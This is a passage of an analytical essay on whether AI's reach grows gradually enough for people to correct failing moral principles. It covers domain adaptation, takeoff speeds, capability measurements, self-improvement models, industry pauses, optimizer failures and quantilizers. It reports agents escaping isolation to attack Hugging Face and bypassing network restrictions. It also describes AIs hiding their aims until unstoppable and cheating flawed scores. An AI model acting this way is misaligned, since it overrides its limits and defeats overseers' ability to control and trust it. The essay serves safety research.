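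A machine with no mentor could decline to act. In Liaw and Plaut's *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), a machine explores situations close to the familiar ones and falls back on a safe course of action in remote ones. The method again assumes the bound L, meaning that performance doesn't drop suddenly as situations become stranger. There is evidence that current AI can be cautious in this way with little loss of helpfulness. When Plaut and his collaborators told 12 language models to quit simulated tasks that looked too risky, average safety rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Plaut admits that the instructions might have worked just by reminding the models to be careful.

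Liaw and Plaut's proof also assumes that every situation comes at random from the same mix. People who worry about AI's growing reach expect next year's mix to be different. Declining to act isn't always safe, since an AI that runs a hospital's emergency department, for example, can't simply stop.

### Adapting to gradual change

Gradual domain adaptation is the problem of adjusting a model to data that changes little by little. It shows what small steps can achieve when no one corrects the model, without the measurements that explorers get or the answers that mentors give machines.

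Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, trained a model to classify American high school portraits as male or female, using 2,000 labelled photographs from 1905 to 1935. It classified about 98% of other photographs from those years correctly, but only 75% of photographs from 1969 to 1973, after styles had changed. Letting the model label the later photographs and learn from those labels raised its accuracy on them to 77%. When it instead did the same with 14,000 unlabelled photographs from the years between, in chronological order, its accuracy reached 84%.

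Small steps helped because the model still labelled most of the slightly newer photographs correctly, so it mostly learned from correct labels. After a big jump, it would have learned from its own mistakes. The researchers repeated the comparison on artificial data and on images of handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, with these results on the final data:

| Percentage correct | Artificial data | Rotated digits | Portraits |
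|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 47.7 | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| One big jump | 49.6 | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| All new data pooled together | 92.5 | 38.0 | 78.9 |
| Step by step | 98.8 | 87.9 | 83.8 |

The pooled method used the same intermediate examples but not in order. On the rotated digits, most of the improvement came from using them in order.

Kumar and colleagues proved a guarantee that requires each shift to be smaller than the gap the model keeps between its dividing line and the examples on either side. If an example sits two units from the line and moves one unit, it stays on the correct side. The guarantee limits the model's loss, a measure of error between 0 and 1, but this limit grows at each step by a factor of 2/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the size of the shift divided by the size of the gap. If *s* is one half, the factor is 4, and a loss of 0.01 could reach 0.64 in three steps. Smaller shifts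 bring the factor closer to 2 but never below it, so splitting the same total shift into more steps can make the guarantee worse. The researchers also constructed a case in which the loss doubles every two steps, growing from 0.01 to at least 0.5 in 14 steps.

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a much milder limit, in which error adds up from step to step instead of multiplying. The two papers analyse slightly different versions of the procedure, which probably explains part of the difference. Wang and colleagues' limit increases with the total distance the data has moved, and with the number of steps, because the model learns from a limited sample each time. But each step also supplies new examples, so some intermediate number of steps should be best. In their experiments on four datasets, error first fell and then rose as they added steps, as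 predicted.

Small steps do not make a long series of changes safe if nobody checks the results along the way. Judgements about consent, for example, could gradually go wrong. People who are used to AI advice judge whether AI persuasion is acceptable, and people whom AI has persuaded then judge whether it may alter what people want. Each judgement might differ only slightly from the one before, yet the last might have appalled the first judges. Periodic checks against something outside this chain, such as the judgement of people who have used AI very little, would limit how far the error builds up.

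The model also needs some pressure to change. Without regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its data too closely, it can match its own labels perfectly by staying as it is. Removing regularization cut accuracy on the rotated digits from 83.8% to 45.8%. People who judge every new case by what a moral principle implies have a similar problem, since they will never find a counterexample to it.

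The most useful result for gradual exposure may be a case where Kumar and colleagues found that gradual adaptation failed. They changed the rotated-digits experiment so that each stage mixed nearly upright digits with digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, and the rotated share grew by a twentieth at a time. The mixture changed gradually, but no digit was rotated by an intermediate amount. The model adapted step by step classified 33.5% of digits correctly, about the same as the 33.0% for the model adapted in one jump.

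A company that releases an AI system to 1% of its users, then 10%, then everyone, gradually changes the mixture of situations the system faces, but each user may present it with an entirely new situation on the first day. A staged release can still help, because the company can notice failures among the first users and stop. This depends on people checking the results, and it doesn't make the moral step from familiar situations to new ones any smaller.

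### The timing condition

The explorer stands still to take a measurement, and the mentor answers at once. AI's reach can keep growing while people investigate a failure and argue about what to do. The timing condition describes how quickly they must respond. The argument for gradual exposure holds only if

notice time + revision time < *T* × log₂(*R*₂/*R*₁).

Notice time runs from a principle's first failure until people recognize it, and revision time runs from then until a corrected principle is in force. *T* is how long AI's reach takes to double, *R*₁ is the reach at which the principle starts to fail, and *R*₂ is the reach at which people can no longer repair the failure. The ratio *R*₂/*R*₁ measures the margin. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is the number of doublings between *R*₁ and *R*₂, so multiplying it by *T* gives the time available for noticing and revising.

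The condition is only an illustration, because reach isn't really a single number and may not double at regular intervals. In an example with invented numbers, suppose that *R*₂ is four times *R*₁ and that reach doubles every four months. Reach then takes eight months to grow from *R*₁ to *R*₂. If people take three months to notice the failure and two to revise the principle, they finish with three months to spare. If revision takes twelve months, they need fifteen in total, and by then reach is more than 13 times *R*₁.

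Even when people correct a failed principle in five months, AI's reach by then is about 2.4 times what it was when the principle first failed. A correction that fixes only the original case may already be out of date.

A bigger margin adds less time than it seems to. Doubling it from 4 to 8 adds only four months, while doubling *T* adds eight, for a total of sixteen, which is enough even for the slow revision. People have less time if growth speeds up. For example, if the first doubling takes four months and the second takes two, they have six months instead of eight.

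They would also do better if they could stop AI's reach from growing once they noticed a failure, just as the explorer stops at every measurement. Then they would only have to notice the failure and stop the growth within the eight months. If noticing took three months and stopping took two, they would be fast enough, even if revision took twelve months or longer. This requires an institution that can stop the growth and a failure clear enough to persuade it to do so.

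The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because people who respond in time may still choose a bad correction. They also can't calculate the deadline in advance, because they learn roughly what *R*₁ was only when the failure comes to light, and they may not learn *R*₂ until AI has passed it. If a principle's first failure is already beyond repair, *R*₂ equals *R*₁ and the logarithm is zero, so people have no time to respond however slowly AI's reach grows. They can then prevent the harm only by foreseeing it.

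## How fast AI reaches new situations

People can partly check the premise that AI's reach grows in small steps. Several organizations track how quickly AI systems improve, and economists have modelled whether progress will soon speed up. Most of this work measures what the systems can do, which only partly determines their reach. The results are also easy to misread because "gradual" has several meanings.

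### What "gradual" means

When people call AI progress gradual, some mean that each step is small, so next year's systems will face situations only slightly stranger than this year's. Others mean that progress is predictable, so extending last year's trend line roughly predicts this year's result. "Gradual" can also mean slow, with months or years between new kinds of situations.

Progress can be gradual in one sense but not in others. A company that releases a far stronger model every January is predictable, but each release is a large step. A system that improves slightly every night takes small steps but could still become unrecognizable within a year. Gradual exposure requires small steps with enough time between them for people to learn from each one. Predictability helps people prepare, but it doesn't replace that time.

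OpenAI hopes for a "continuous world", in which people learn from each system how to make the next one safe. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, whose author does not speak for the whole institute, argues that continuous progress could still bring extreme change. It says forecasters usually call progress continuous when each new observation fits the trend in past data. OpenAI also expects AI to start transforming the world within a few years, and eventually to make it more different from today's world than today's is from that of the 1500s. The author argues that predictability is no comfort "if the thing you can predict is that the situation will be insane".

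Suppose five centuries of change happened evenly over five years. Each day would bring a hundred days' worth of change, which might still look like a small step. But if people took five months to notice and correct a failing principle, about forty years' worth of change would happen in that time.

OpenAI could answer that it meant the size of the steps, and that many small steps can add up to a huge change. This is coherent, and the MIRI response doesn't show that any single step will be large. But people learn very little from small steps that come too quickly, so OpenAI would also have to say how much time it expects between them.

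### Slow and fast takeoff

Researchers call the rise from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI a takeoff. A fast takeoff happens too quickly for institutions to respond during it. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. But it is hard to say when a takeoff has begun or ended.

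In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He thought a slow takeoff more likely because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. On this reasoning, someone will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one, and the slightly worse one will already transform the world. The argument supports small steps but leaves open how many months each step will take.

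"Slow" here is much faster than anything the world economy has done before. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year it takes about 23 years to double. A commenter on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* worked out roughly where the boundary lies if AI can do the same work as people. Suppose human workers produce 100 units a year and AI's output triples every year:

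| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and slight growth in human output would complete the doubling. It then doubles again in the fifth year alone. So this takeoff is just slow enough to pass Christiano's test, and it would fail if AI's output grew much faster than threefold a year. The commenter once put the chance of a fast takeoff, by this test, at 30% and later raised it to 40–50%.

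If a legislature started work on a law in year 2 and passed it in year 4, AI would go from doing a tenth as much work as people to doing as much as people in that time. A takeoff that counts as slow under Christiano's test could easily be too fast for institutions to respond. The test also provides no early warning, since an AI could, for example, become dangerously good at persuasion well before it had much effect on world output.

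### What the measurements show

A widely used measure of AI progress, from the AI-testing nonprofit METR, is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated this length at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

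The difference between these two rates matters for the timing condition. In the earlier example, people could no longer repair a failure once AI's reach had quadrupled. If reach grew as fast as task length, those two doublings would take about 13 months at the slower rate and just under six at the faster. People who needed five months to notice and correct the failure would have eight months to spare at the slower rate and less than one at the faster. Reach may grow more slowly or more quickly than task length, and nobody has measured it directly.

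The faster rate was probably a slight overestimate. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.2 months.

METR can no longer tell from its measure whether progress is speeding up. When it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, it could say only that the model's task length was at least 16 hours, and it considers higher values unreliable with its current tasks. If a model succeeds at nearly all of those tasks, there is little evidence of how much further it could go. Longer tasks would help, but they take longer to build and to check.

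Forecasts based on such measurements change a lot. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, updated its prediction of when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months, partly because of METR's new version. A regulator who had planned for late 2029 would have lost more than a year of preparation.

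Epoch AI, a research organization, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen quickly and steadily, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch puts the average since September 2024 at about 14 points a year.

AI models improved quickly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. On September 3, less than six months after the release, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

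Both results can be right because a steady gain in ability can produce a sudden gain in success. Suppose a system must get all 20 steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 77% of the time, it finishes the task about 0.5% of the time. At 97.7% per step, it finishes about 63% of the time. The error rate per step could fall tenfold like this along a smooth trend, but someone tracking only finished tasks would see almost no success for a long time and then a jump. ARC Prize does not calculate its scores this way, so the example shows only how such a jump could happen. Averaging many tests into one index also smooths out jumps, because different tests jump at different times.

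This weakens the first premise even if general progress stays smooth. New situations arise for a principle when AI becomes able to do a particular thing, such as keep up a month-long campaign to change one person's mind. If that takes many steps in a row, AI may go from never managing it to usually managing it within a few months. People would then have had little chance to see how half-successful campaigns strain the consent principle.

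Testers can look for this by measuring the separate steps as well as the finished task. In the example, the success rate per step would have risen visibly before the system completed many tasks. But testers have to know in advance which task to break into steps.

### Whether AI will speed up its own progress

AI companies now use AI for much of their research. If better AI speeds up this research, and the research then improves AI further, progress could accelerate sharply. Davidson and Houlden modelled this loop in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), building on earlier work by Davidson and Daniel Eth. In their scenario, an AI company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company's computing power stays the same, so all further progress comes from better software.

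Two forces then work against each other. Better software provides more research labour, but the easiest improvements come first, so each new one is harder to find. In the model, the time that software takes to double in quality changes with every doubling:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(β − *p*).

Here *p* measures how much extra progress comes from extra AI labour, after allowing for researchers who duplicate each other's work and experiments that have to wait for computing power. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating if their ratio, *r* = *p*/β, is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less.

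With invented values of 0.6 for *p* and 0.5 for β, *r* is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. If the first takes a month, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 15 months. Software can't improve without limit, so Davidson and Houlden make *r* fall to zero as software approaches a ceiling. If β were 0.7, each doubling would take about 7% longer than the last, and the acceleration would die out.

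Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of *r* is also 1.2, but their range runs from 0.4 to 3.6. They also expect software progress to become about eight times as fast as soon as AI takes over the research, so a burst of progress is possible even if *r* is below 1. They put the chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in less than one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20%. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

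The estimates assume that the company never stops to let people understand what the AI has discovered, check that it is safe or consider the legal risks. They therefore describe what might happen if nobody tries to slow things down. People who read them as forecasts of what AI will do to society overlook their own ability to intervene.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that a 1% change in another produces. Better algorithms affect the search for further improvements directly, and they also produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. Acceleration sustains itself if

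direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1.

Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, the effect of algorithms on capability is 0.8 and the effect of capability on research is 0.5. The total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is below 1, so the growth rate falls over time. If AI became much more useful in research and the effect of capability on research rose to 0.9, the total would be 1.12 and the growth rate would rise. These numbers are invented, but they show how an improvement in one link could turn a falling growth rate into a rising one.

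Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each one-point rise in the Epoch index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for acceleration to sustain itself. They estimated that the actual productivity gain per point had been around 9% since the arrival of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and edit software on their own. That was below the threshold, but the gain had been increasing. Davidson and Houlden modelled what would happen after AI had taken over all of the research, so their results don't conflict with this estimate.

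Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI might get much better at the narrow skills involved in AI research without getting much better at other work. Explosive progress inside a laboratory would then do less to extend AI's reach outside it. Shortages of data, computing power or human judgement could also stop the acceleration. In a METR note (2026), two of these researchers wrote that the evidence for any of these obstacles was not overwhelming, and that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

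GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarizes a September 2026 paper in which 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and the chief scientist of OpenAI, argue that automating AI research might compress years of progress into months or less. They reason that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, but companies can copy AI systems and run them side by side, so automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers. They note that Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier.

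That rise is striking, though Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The technologist Ramez Naam was more sceptical in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) and read the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, a Help Net Security report from the same month, noted that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI gave its agents. These findings are compatible with Anthropic's figure, since an AI can take over a growing share of the work without speeding up the whole process if people remain the slowest part of it.

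According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, the 22 researchers also acknowledge that limits on computing hardware, work that is hard to automate fully and diminishing returns to research could each slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. On the evidence so far, a self-sustaining acceleration had probably not begun by September 2026, but a policy that depended on its never beginning would be reckless.

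### A century in a decade

Change could outpace people even without such a loop. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the number of AI systems companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because each system needs about a tenth of the computing power it needed the year before and companies have about 2.5 times as much.

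If AI and human research effort were equal at the start of a year and then grew at these rates, total effort would be about 13 times as large by the end of the year. Progress would grow by less, because research usually has diminishing returns. But the gap between the two growth rates is so large that only severely diminishing returns could cancel it.

To illustrate such rapid change, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the history of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. In this version, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the project to build it starts. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

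Even if AI sped up events, people would still think and argue at their usual speed, and elections would still come at fixed intervals. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They conclude that institutions will have no time to learn by trial and error, which gradual exposure relies on.

They expect the acceleration to be uneven. Research that depends on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, would speed up most, while slow and expensive experiments would hold back drug development and particle physics. This is a problem for the consent principle. Persuasive AI and minds built to consent would both be software, so they might come early, before medicine or industry had changed enough for most people to notice anything unusual.

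### Capability and reach

The range of situations AI reaches also depends on what people allow it to do and how widely they use it. For example, the public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced requests about hacking, while a small group of testers can use its full abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). Both groups use the same underlying model.

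The software around a model also affects what it can do. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 and, on the same day, 99.9% with different software that used OpenAI's features for managing the information Astra was working with. The lower score is the fair one to compare with other models, but the higher one also matters for judging what situations Astra can handle, because the model didn't have to change to reach it.

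AI can therefore reach new situations without becoming more capable. A charity that has used a model for months to draft letters could give it donors' phone numbers and let it call them. Even if a company stopped training new models, its thousands of customers could still find such uses for the existing ones.

People can also limit where AI is used while its capability grows, which is the best reason to think that AI will keep moving into new situations in small steps. Cunningham and colleagues expect that political and regulatory constraints could slow deployment substantially even if the technical conditions for acceleration were met. A hospital, for example, can keep a step small by letting an AI suggest treatments for a year before letting it prescribe them, whatever the AI could have done on the first day.

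Permissions work only if AI systems stay within them. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) described several cases in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached real systems during testing. In the most serious case, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages in July 2026, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). The agents expanded their reach in a single unauthorized step, during a test of their capabilities.

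### Pausing and slowing down

In response to these incidents, OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic also responded by pausing some of its riskier training for several weeks and halting cybersecurity testing by outside groups, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

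In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause, stopping all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident of additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India traced this pause to an agent that had bypassed a network restriction on September 20 to query an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead tied it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

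These pauses are good evidence that companies can stop quickly, even at great expense, which would make the timing condition much easier to meet. But they followed security breaches, which are dramatic and easy to recognize. If an AI canvasser slowly wore down donors' judgement, there would be no such breach, and the charity using it might be pleased with the results. The pauses also lasted weeks or had no stated end, so they are little evidence of whether a company would stop for the years it can take to revise moral principles.

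Competition makes longer pauses harder. *The end of voluntary pauses*, published by Transformer, reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. *We Should Slow Down*, a post by an AI researcher, supported a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" and argued that companies can't slow down by themselves because they have to justify their valuations and pay off debts, so only government can make them. It also praised companies that release models for anyone to run, because they keep two powerful firms from controlling AI. But those releases make slowing down harder, because a model is hard to withdraw once people have downloaded it.

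Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a way for AI developers to slow down together in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators whatever others did. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the companies needed to pace themselves and promised to match that commitment. Of the three steps, it is the easiest for a company to carry out alone, but it slows progress the least.

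Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Coordination would add little if companies could be trusted to delay on their own, but a company that delays while its rivals continue loses customers and barely slows the overall growth of AI's reach. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI.

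Delaying releases can make exposure less gradual. If a company keeps training models for a year but releases none, the public goes straight from the old model to one that is a year better, with no chance to learn from the systems in between. Slowing the training itself, or releasing the intermediate models to limited groups, avoids this.

Governments could set the pace instead, but they are slow. Earlier in 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to pass a law, and that in that time AI could go from a toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Amodei thinks this once justified waiting, because early laws would probably have missed the real risks, but he thinks the dangers are now clear enough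 to act on.

His proposal would let the government block or reverse the release of a powerful model that independent testing showed to be unsafe. To prevent political abuse, it would apply only to risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research. It would not cover an AI that weakened the consent principle by persuading people too well. InfoCom reports that the 22 researchers' proposals include limits on how quickly capabilities may grow. Such limits would be much harder to agree on, but they would give people more time to notice failures that nobody had thought to list.

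## How a small step can produce a large moral failure

Suppose an AI scores every option by some principle and always takes the one with the highest score. Today's best option scores 10. On reflection people would say it is worth 9, so the principle is slightly too generous, but nobody minds. Then one new option appears that scores 10.5 and is truly worth −50. The AI switches to it at once, which raises its score by half a point but lowers the true value of its choice by 59.

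The AI's principle, its intelligence and its old options are unchanged. Adding one option is about the smallest possible expansion of AI's reach. So however slowly that reach grows, a small step beyond the tested region can lead to a very large error.

### Why the choice jumps

If this optimizer's best option scores 10, it will never pick a new option that scores 9.9, however terrible that option is, but it will switch entirely to one that scores 10.1. As options are added one at a time, the AI's conduct stays the same for long stretches and then changes completely when a new option outscores the current best. The bound L in the safe-exploration proofs doesn't prevent this, because it only limits how much safety can change over a given distance, and an optimizer can go from one end of its options to the other in a single choice.

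It may look like bad luck that the principle overrated the new option so badly. But searching for high scores also means searching for overrated options, and the more options there are, the more likely the search is to find one. Say that the principle judges nearly everything correctly but badly overrates one option in 10,000, enough to put it at the top of the list:

| Options available | Chance that a random choice is the bad kind | Chance that the highest-scoring choice is the bad kind |
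|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | over 99.9% |

Someone who chose at random would run the same small risk however many options there were. The optimizer's risk approaches certainty as the number of options grows, because it always takes a bad option once one exists. Good behavior with 1,000 options was the most likely result, and people who saw it would have learned almost nothing about how the optimizer would behave with 100,000.

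### More options, more problems

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, calls this kind of failure a "context disaster": an AI does good while it is weak and harm once it is more capable. One cause he describes is an AI that hides its aims until nobody can stop it. Another, which he labels "more options, more problems", involves no deceit. Let *U* be the score that the AI's preferences give an outcome, and *V* what the outcome is really worth to people, with zero meaning that they would have done equally well never to run the AI. The failure then goes like this:

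1. The early AI can understand or carry out only a few plans. The one with the highest *U* also has a *V* above zero.
2. People watch the results, find them good, and conclude that the AI wants roughly what they want.
3. The AI becomes more intelligent or gets new tools, and can now choose among many more plans.
4. It again picks the plan with the highest *U*. This plan was not available before, and its *V* is below zero.

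In the opening example, *V* falls from 9 to −50 while *U* rises. The AI does not malfunction at any step, and its preferences never change.

Yudkowsky compares testing a weak AI to drawing balls from one barrel in order to learn about another. He grants that people can learn something about a barrel from a similar one, but he thinks they should hardly be surprised if a weak AI's good conduct doesn't last.

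He illustrates this with a fable. Some programmers want an AI that makes people happy, so they train it to produce smiles. At first it can do that only by performing its tasks well. Later it controls some simple robots and finds that tickling people also works. The programmers forbid this, but the AI still aims to produce smiles. Then it learns that heroin works too. Eventually it can rearrange matter on a large scale, and it turns everything within reach into tiny molecular smiley faces.

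This example partly supports the defender of gradual exposure, because the tickling came long before the smiley faces and served as a warning. Mild abuses of a principle are often easier to think of and carry out than terrible ones, so it is reasonable to expect them first. But this depends on the options becoming available separately, and an AI that gains access to the internet gets thousands of options on the same day. If tickling scores 10.2 and heroin 10.5, and a single software update makes both possible, the AI goes straight to heroin and nobody sees the tickling.

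### Why the best score is often at an extreme

Yudkowsky uses the term "edge instantiation" for the tendency of the highest score to lie at the edge of what is possible. Suppose an AI has £100 to spend and is scored on the number of smiling faces, with printed faces counting as much as real ones. It could pay for an evening out for a lonely person, which produces 50 smiles, or print 10,000 smiling stickers at a penny each. Splitting the money scores lower than spending it all on stickers, so the AI spends nothing on the lonely person.

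The same thing happens with any scoring rule that keeps rising in some direction. Giving up things the rule leaves out doesn't lower the score, so an optimizer may give up all of them. Moral principles leave out a great deal, partly because nobody in ordinary life has the power to trade those things away. Alexander's universe tiled with rats on heroin is the extreme result of following a principle that counts only pleasure.

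This problem is an example of *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once someone selects for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four forms of the law, which tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization. In the mildest, the chosen option is slightly overrated because selection favours options whose scores are too high by chance, like the one that scored 10 and was worth 9. In a more severe form, the measure tracks value well over the ordinary range but not at the extremes, where the −50 option lies. If that ordering is right, people who test a weak system will mostly see the mild form, and could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the principle's errors are always small.

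### Systems that don't take the maximum

An AI that chose at random among its 100 best options would lose much less on average. If 99 of them are worth 9 and one is worth −50, the average is (99 × 9 − 50)/100 = 8.41, a loss of 0.59 instead of 59.

Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, developed this idea in a 2016 paper on what she called quantilizers. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2015), describes the method. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top slice, such as the best 1%.

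A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction *q* of a base distribution makes any action at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was in that distribution. If the base distribution is human behavior and people do some terrible thing once in a million decisions, a top-1% quantilizer does it at most once in 10,000. This limit holds even if the quantilizer can't recognize the terrible thing and its designers never thought of it.

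But the average of 8.41 depends on only one of the top 100 options being bad. With 16 bad options, it would be −0.44, which is worse than doing nothing, and AI's growing reach might well add overrated options faster than good ones. Drawing on human conduct prevents this, because people rarely or never do strange new things, but it also keeps the AI from finding good new ones. It works best where people already know how to behave. In a situation nobody has faced, there is no human conduct to draw on, so the designers have to guess what a sensible person would do.

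The bound also allows a rare vice to become common. If human canvassers make donors feel guilty in one call in a hundred, and guilt raises a lot of money, a top-1% quantilizer could use guilt in every call. MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows when the guarantee holds by splitting what people want into the part the score captures and the part it leaves out. If the omitted part can only make an action worse than its score, and lowers the results of the people who demonstrate the task by at most *k* on average, then the quantilizer's average result is at least its average score minus *k*/*q*. With *k* = 0.1, the average loss is at most 1 point for the top 10% (*q* = 0.1) and at most 10 points for the top 1% (*q* = 0.01). A 10-point loss could wipe out the whole benefit in the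 opening example.

If the score can also underrate actions without limit, the guarantee no longer holds. Human conduct might be acceptable overall only because people are often kind in ways the score doesn't measure. A system that selects high-scoring actions may still cause the harm that people do, without the kindness that made up for it.

In Carey's experiments with three simulated games, AIs that maximized a flawed score learned to cheat. In pinball, the AI trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce forever. Quantilizers did better than the maximizers in all three games. But imitating human players worked somewhat better than quantilizing in two of them, including pinball, the only game to which the guarantee applied.

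Developers may not want to use this protection. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that making agents optimize less strongly would reduce their performance too much to be worthwhile. It describes limiting how far ahead an AI plans as more promising, and cites experiments in which this stopped language models from cheating in ways that take several steps.

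### Several principles at once

People rarely follow only one principle, and today's language models don't seem to either. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models changed how much weight they gave to outcomes, rights, intentions, fairness and the duties of a role, depending on the scenario. Preventing harm and being fair usually limited how much weight the models gave to loyalty, authority or self-interest.

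A second principle could stop the switch in the opening example by giving the new option a terrible score. The AI would then go wrong only if both principles overrated the same option. If each badly overrates one option in 10,000 and the errors are unrelated, both overrate only one in 100 million. But the errors probably are related, because people fitted both principles to the same familiar cases. If half of the options that one principle overrates are also overrated by the other, both overrate one in 20,000. That only halves the original danger, and a little more growth in AI's reach would cancel the reduction.

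Holding several principles also creates abrupt changes of verdict, because a small change in the story can let one consideration outweigh another. The eight models, like most people, distinguished between pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley and pushing someone off a footbridge to stop it, although both kill one person to save several. Many people think this distinction is correct, so an abrupt change of verdict isn't in itself an error. But people who see an AI judge one case well can't assume that it will judge a similar one the same way.

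### Only the cases that arise

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Carlsmith responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods produce AIs with strange motives, which a powerful enough AI would pursue until nothing people value was left. Carlsmith accepts that long-term goals have to be almost exactly right if a very powerful system optimizes hard for them. But he thinks developers should aim for AI that follows instructions and rejects "rogue" options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. In his view, the AI needs to reject these options only on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, meaning those that give it a real chance to go rogue, and not in every conceivable case.

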